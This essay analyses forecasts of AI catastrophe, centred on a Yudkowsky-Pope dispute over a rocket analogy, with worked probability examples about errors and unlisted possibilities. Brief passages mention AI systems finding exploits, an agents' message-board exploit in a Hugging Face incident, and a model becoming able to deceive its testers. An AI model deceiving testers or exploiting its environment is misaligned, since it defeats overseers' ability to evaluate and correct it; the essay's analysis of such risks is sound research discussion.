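If Yudkowsky's remark meant that people who expect AI safety to be easy should worry about being wrong, Pope agreed. He is one of those people, and he accepted that finding a mistake in his own reasoning should make him more worried. But he concluded from the recording that Yudkowsky was talking about Yudkowsky's own mistakes, and he thought that reasoning was badly wrong. Pope saw Yudkowsky as more like a commentator listing reasons why a rocket will fail than the engineer building it. A misunderstanding by the engineer makes the rocket less likely to fly, but a mistake in the commentator's reasons for expecting failure makes it more likely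 to fly.

Suppose a critic starts with even odds of failure and considers ten independent arguments. Nine each double the odds and one halves them, which brings the odds to 256 to 1, or 99.6 percent. If one of the nine is wrong, the odds fall to 128 to 1, or 99.2 percent. If the argument that halved the odds is wrong, they rise to 512 to 1, or 99.8 percent. If an argument picked at random is wrong, correcting for it is nine times as likely to lower her estimate as to raise it, so Pope is right about the direction.

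The change is tiny, however, because eight other arguments still point to failure. A single error matters much more if the arguments share an assumption. If all nine depend on the idea that trained systems try to maximize their scores, and that idea is false, only the hopeful argument is left and the chance of failure drops to 33 percent.

Pope could imagine the remark making sense only if Yudkowsky had started out even more pessimistic, for example by putting humanity's chance of surviving AI at one in a million before the evidence raised it to one in 10,000. Losing some of that evidence would then be bad news. Pope saw no sign that Yudkowsky thought this way. More generally, when a forecaster discards a faulty argument, her estimate moves back toward what she would have believed without it. Whether that is good or bad news depends on whether she would have been more or less hopeful without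 the argument.

Later in the interview, Yudkowsky said he would keep working because he might be wrong in a way that made the problem much easier. He and Pope therefore agree that such errors are possible but disagree about how likely they are.

### Overlooked solutions and lucky accidents

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agreed in a comment that the rocket comparison was bad. People assessing a technical problem in advance try to think of everything that could go wrong and of ways to fix it. They might see that the heat of reentry will destroy the ship but fail to imagine a new heat-resistant tile. Byrnes thought this was an ordinary oversight that would leave them too pessimistic.

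Matthew Gray replied that Yudkowsky was making a different claim, that people rarely solve a technical problem by accident. Thomas Edison would have been unlikely to pick tungsten for his light bulb without thinking hard about filaments, and the change to tungsten took decades.

Byrnes and Gray are both right about the cases they have in mind. Byrnes's critic overlooks a solution that engineers later find by working on the problem, while Gray's builder would have to solve the problem without trying to. Critics are therefore more likely to be too pessimistic about dangers that people have noticed and are working on than about dangers that nobody has noticed.

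Overlooking problems and underestimating engineers' ability to solve them are errors that can partly cancel out. Suppose a critic has identified five separate problems and gives each a 50 percent chance of being solved, so she puts the chance of solving all five at 3 percent. If engineers are better than she thinks and each problem has an 80 percent chance of being solved, the chance of solving all five is 33 percent. If there are also three problems she hasn't noticed, each with the same 80 percent chance, the chance of solving all eight is 17 percent. That is still higher than her estimate, so she was too pessimistic overall.

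Byrnes answered that Gray's reading didn't fit the context, because Yudkowsky had been assessing how hard the problem was, not describing his own design. Gray accepted that something was missing from the argument. He restated it as the claim that things usually turn out harder than people think and seldom easier. But he found it strange to count Yudkowsky among those people, since outside observers often overestimate difficulty. Gray wished Yudkowsky had addressed whether the expertise that matters is in making AI systems capable or in making them do what people want.

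### Whose error is it?

Much of the dispute goes away once we ask who made the mistake.

| Where the error lies | Rocket example | AI example | Usual effect on the chance of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The builder's plan | A pump is weaker than the design requires | A safety test misses a kind of cheating | Raises it |
| The critic's argument | The critic didn't foresee a better heat shield | The critic wrongly thought that models couldn't learn human concepts | Lowers it |
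| A model that both share | Both misjudge the winds at high altitude | Both expect future AI to be trained the way today's is | Either |

Errors in a plan tend to hurt because a plan works only if its parts fit together, and most changes make them fit less well. Builders also choose the plan that looks best to them, which favors plans whose flaws they have overlooked. This selection effect is regressional Goodhart's law applied to planning. It is a good reason to distrust a developer who says a safety plan will work, but it gives a critic who already expects the plan to fail no reason to become more confident.

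A careful engineer can also allow for her own mistakes. Gray notes that Yudkowsky's argument depends on engineers usually being too optimistic, and that it would fail if they were well calibrated or pessimistic. Suppose an engineer gives her rocket a 60 percent chance of flying, and 60 percent of the rockets she gives that chance do fly. Learning that the design must contain some unknown mistake shouldn't change her estimate, because it already accounts for such mistakes.

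If a plan and the argument against it share a model that turns out to be wrong, both may lose their support. *Transcript Yudkowsky on Bankless Follow Up Q and A* suggests that surviving advanced AI may be like solving an engineering problem, which people can't do just because the problem turned out weirder than they expected. Almost every course of action would still lead to a bad result. This is a sensible warning to anyone who hopes that a bad plan will work because the world turns out to be strange.

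The argument also depends on the claim that almost every course of action fails, which Pope would dispute. Very few arrangements of metal and fuel will fly, so a builder without a good design has almost no chance of success. If most reasonable ways of training an AI produced acceptable behavior, a builder's confusion would do far less harm. Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares support their case with parables and analogies instead of evidence. That complaint applies to the rocket remark, which assumes without evidence that safe AI is as small a target as a working rocket. The theorems about omitted variables give some independent support for a small target, but only when their conditions hold.

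Even if the analogy with rockets is good, it doesn't imply that disaster is nearly certain. In *The Rocket Alignment Problem Part 2*, a commenter supposes that deploying powerful AI safely is exactly as hard as getting a rocket with twice the thrust of any tested before to fly correctly on its first launch, then asks how much more it would cost to succeed without testing similarly large rockets. If it cost 10 percent more, the problem would be real but manageable, and even a doubling would leave disaster far from certain. A tenfold increase would create a hard political problem, because somebody would have to persuade developers to pay.

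SpaceX has lost several Starship rockets in tests. According to the commenter, these losses show only that avoiding every failure would have added at least 1 percent, or maybe 10 percent, to the cost. A company that can afford to lose rockets has little reason to pay extra to avoid losing them. The failures are therefore weak evidence about what SpaceX could have achieved if the first launch had to succeed.

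### How earlier expectations turned out

Pope supports his view with cases in which experts overestimated how hard something would be. One concerns generative adversarial networks (GANs), a method that trains one neural network to produce images and another to tell them from real ones. In a discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky doubted that a complicated scheme for training AI systems would work on the first try with only six months of extra work. He wrote that in a world where it did, GANs would also have worked on the first try. Ian Goodfellow, who invented GANs, says they did work on the first try, in less than 24 hours.

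Gray counted this as a point against Yudkowsky. But he had heard rumors that many people had tried similar ideas and failed before Goodfellow succeeded, and researchers seldom publish failures. If 40 groups each had a 5 percent chance of succeeding on the first try, there would be an 87 percent chance that at least one would succeed. One success was enough for GANs because everyone else could copy it. A safety method could spread the same way, but if any single developer could cause a disaster, the method would help only if the others adopted it in time.

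Pope's other example is deep learning itself. Learning theorists expected very large networks to memorize their training data and do badly on anything new, but the networks generalized well. This was good news for people who wanted capable AI. Its effect on safety is less clear, because faster progress leaves less time to learn how to control the result. A rocket builder wants both height and good steering, so the remark treats them as parts of one success. But AI could become much more capable than people expected without people getting any better at controlling it.

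Training on human text is a better example of a surprise that helped safety. Yudkowsky often points out that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes but didn't make them care about genetic fitness itself. Pope answers that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution had no way to make them value it. A language model, by contrast, has already learned a lot about human values from human writing by the time developers teach it how to behave. Developers adopted this kind of training largely because it made models capable, so its benefit for safety was close to the lucky accident that Gray thought unlikely.

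A related method uses human preferences throughout training instead of only at the end. One reader compared it to Byrnes's heat-resistant tiles. Another person in the same discussion made a similar case for the method, but later withdrew most of that argument and became somewhat more pessimistic.

Yudkowsky had already granted part of Pope's point, saying that it wouldn't be difficult to align an AI with basic notions of morality. His example of a hard task was getting an AI to copy a strawberry down to its cells without destroying the world as a side effect. Gray likewise thinks that an AI's imitation of ordinary morality offers little protection once people want it to make large changes to the world. An AI's familiarity with human concepts therefore removes one possible obstacle but leaves their main worry in place.

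A LessWrong user called lc made a broader test in 2026 by rereading Yudkowsky's 2022 list of 43 reasons to expect disaster alongside Christiano's reply. The user still agreed with most of the list but concluded that four years of progress had matched Christiano's predictions better. Christiano had expected developers to train models on many short tasks, and AI to contribute to science at first by working closely with people. Yudkowsky had written that skill at the tasks people want would readily carry over to tasks they don't want. In lc's view, this was wrong in the way that matters, because companies were spending billions of dollars on training for particular skills and models were improving fastest at those.

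Readers disputed the verdict. Habryka replied that developers can't make a model much better at one thing without improving it at many others, so training a model to be a better software engineer also makes it a better lawyer. Another reader pointed out that danger might stay low through many small improvements and then jump when a model becomes able to deceive its testers.

The review also dates from about April 2026, three months before the attack on Hugging Face. In it, lc notes that AI agents accept new instructions in the middle of a task without resisting. The attack doesn't contradict that, but it is the kind of surprise that should make a reader of the review more worried. Overall, this record gives some support to Pope's view of the direction of Yudkowsky's errors about recent systems. It is much weaker evidence about the far more powerful systems that most of the list concerns.

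### Adding the unlisted possibilities

To see how much any of this matters, suppose a forecaster gives the possibilities on her list a combined weight of 80 percent and thinks that, if one of them comes about, the chance of failure is 20 percent. These possibilities contribute 0.8 × 20 = 16 percentage points to her total. The catch-all hypothesis has the remaining 20 percent of the weight, so the total is

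16% + 0.2 × (chance of failure given something unlisted).

The table also shows an optimist and a pessimist who give the catch-all the same weight. For the possibilities on their lists, the optimist puts the chance of failure at 5 percent and the pessimist puts it at 95 percent.

| Chance of failure given something unlisted | Forecaster (20% on her list) | Optimist (5%) | Pessimist (95%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
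| 10% | 18% | 6% | 78% |
| 20% | 20% | 8% | 80% |
| 50% | 26% | 14% | 86% |
| 90% | 34% | 22% | 94% |

Going from a hopeful view of the unknown to a very gloomy one raises the forecaster's total probability of failure by 16 points, a substantial change that still leaves success more likely. The weight she gives the catch-all matters as much as the direction. If that weight were 50 percent, the same change would raise her total from 15 to 55 percent.

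In every row, unlisted possibilities raise the optimist's total probability of failure above 5 percent and lower the pessimist's below 95 percent. The pessimist's list already gives failure a 95 percent chance, so unlisted developments would raise her total only if they were even more likely to end in failure, which is very hard to show.

### What kinds of surprise are there?

The argument from optimization pressure doesn't apply equally to everything a forecaster might leave out. At least four kinds of development belong in the catch-all:

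- Exploits that an AI system finds, such as the agents' message board in the Hugging Face incident.
- Discoveries that designers make, such as a training method that removes a whole family of failures.
- Facts about training that were true before anyone noticed them, such as how well very large networks generalize.
- Social events, such as a treaty, a war, or a small disaster that changes public opinion.

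Optimization pressure applies directly only to exploits, because they are the only surprises that the AI system's own search selects for scoring well. Designers also search, but for things that help them. A fact about how networks learn may be good or bad for safety, and no optimizer chose it for either effect. Social events can also go either way. Yudkowsky expects little from them and doubts that even an AI disaster that killed 100,000 people would teach governments much, given how little he thinks they learned from COVID. This judgment about institutions could be correct even if the argument from optimization pressure were false.

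Suppose the forecaster splits her 20 percent for the unlisted evenly among these four kinds and first gives each a 20 percent chance of ending in failure. Her total probability of failure is 20 percent. If she accepts the argument and raises the figure for exploits to 80 percent, the average across the four kinds becomes 35 percent and her total rises to 23 percent. Applying 80 percent to everything unlisted would have raised her total to 32 percent, with three quarters of the increase coming from surprises that the argument doesn't directly concern.

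The categories needn't keep equal shares of the unlisted possibilities. A system that can persuade voters or influence its own training could select some social events and facts about training. If exploits made up half of the unlisted possibilities instead of a quarter, the forecaster's total would be 26 percent. If its premises hold, the argument therefore applies to more of the unlisted possibilities when the system is more capable.

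### Counting the same danger twice

The 23 percent figure is correct only if the forecaster's list left out exploits. Many forecasters include a scenario in which developers optimize a proxy too hard and the system does something harmful that nobody predicted. The probability they give that scenario should already reflect Goodhart's law, even though the details of the exploit are unknown.

In that case the catch-all contains only the other three kinds of surprise. If it still has 20 percent of the weight and a 20 percent chance of failure, the total stays at 20 percent. A forecaster who raised the total to 23 percent would be counting the same danger twice. She can check for this by imagining a harmful exploit that nobody had thought of and asking whether she would file it under a scenario she already had. If she would, the argument may justify revising that scenario's probability, but not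 making a second adjustment for the unknown.

Double counting is an even bigger risk for someone whose estimate is a single overall number. Pope's 5 percent and Yudkowsky's near certainty are both estimates of this kind, and each may already allow for surprises. If Pope had already assumed that designers would discover something useful, he would count that twice if he lowered his figure because they might do so. Yudkowsky would do the same if he used the rocket remark to raise an estimate that already rested on the difficulty of building something correctly on the first try.
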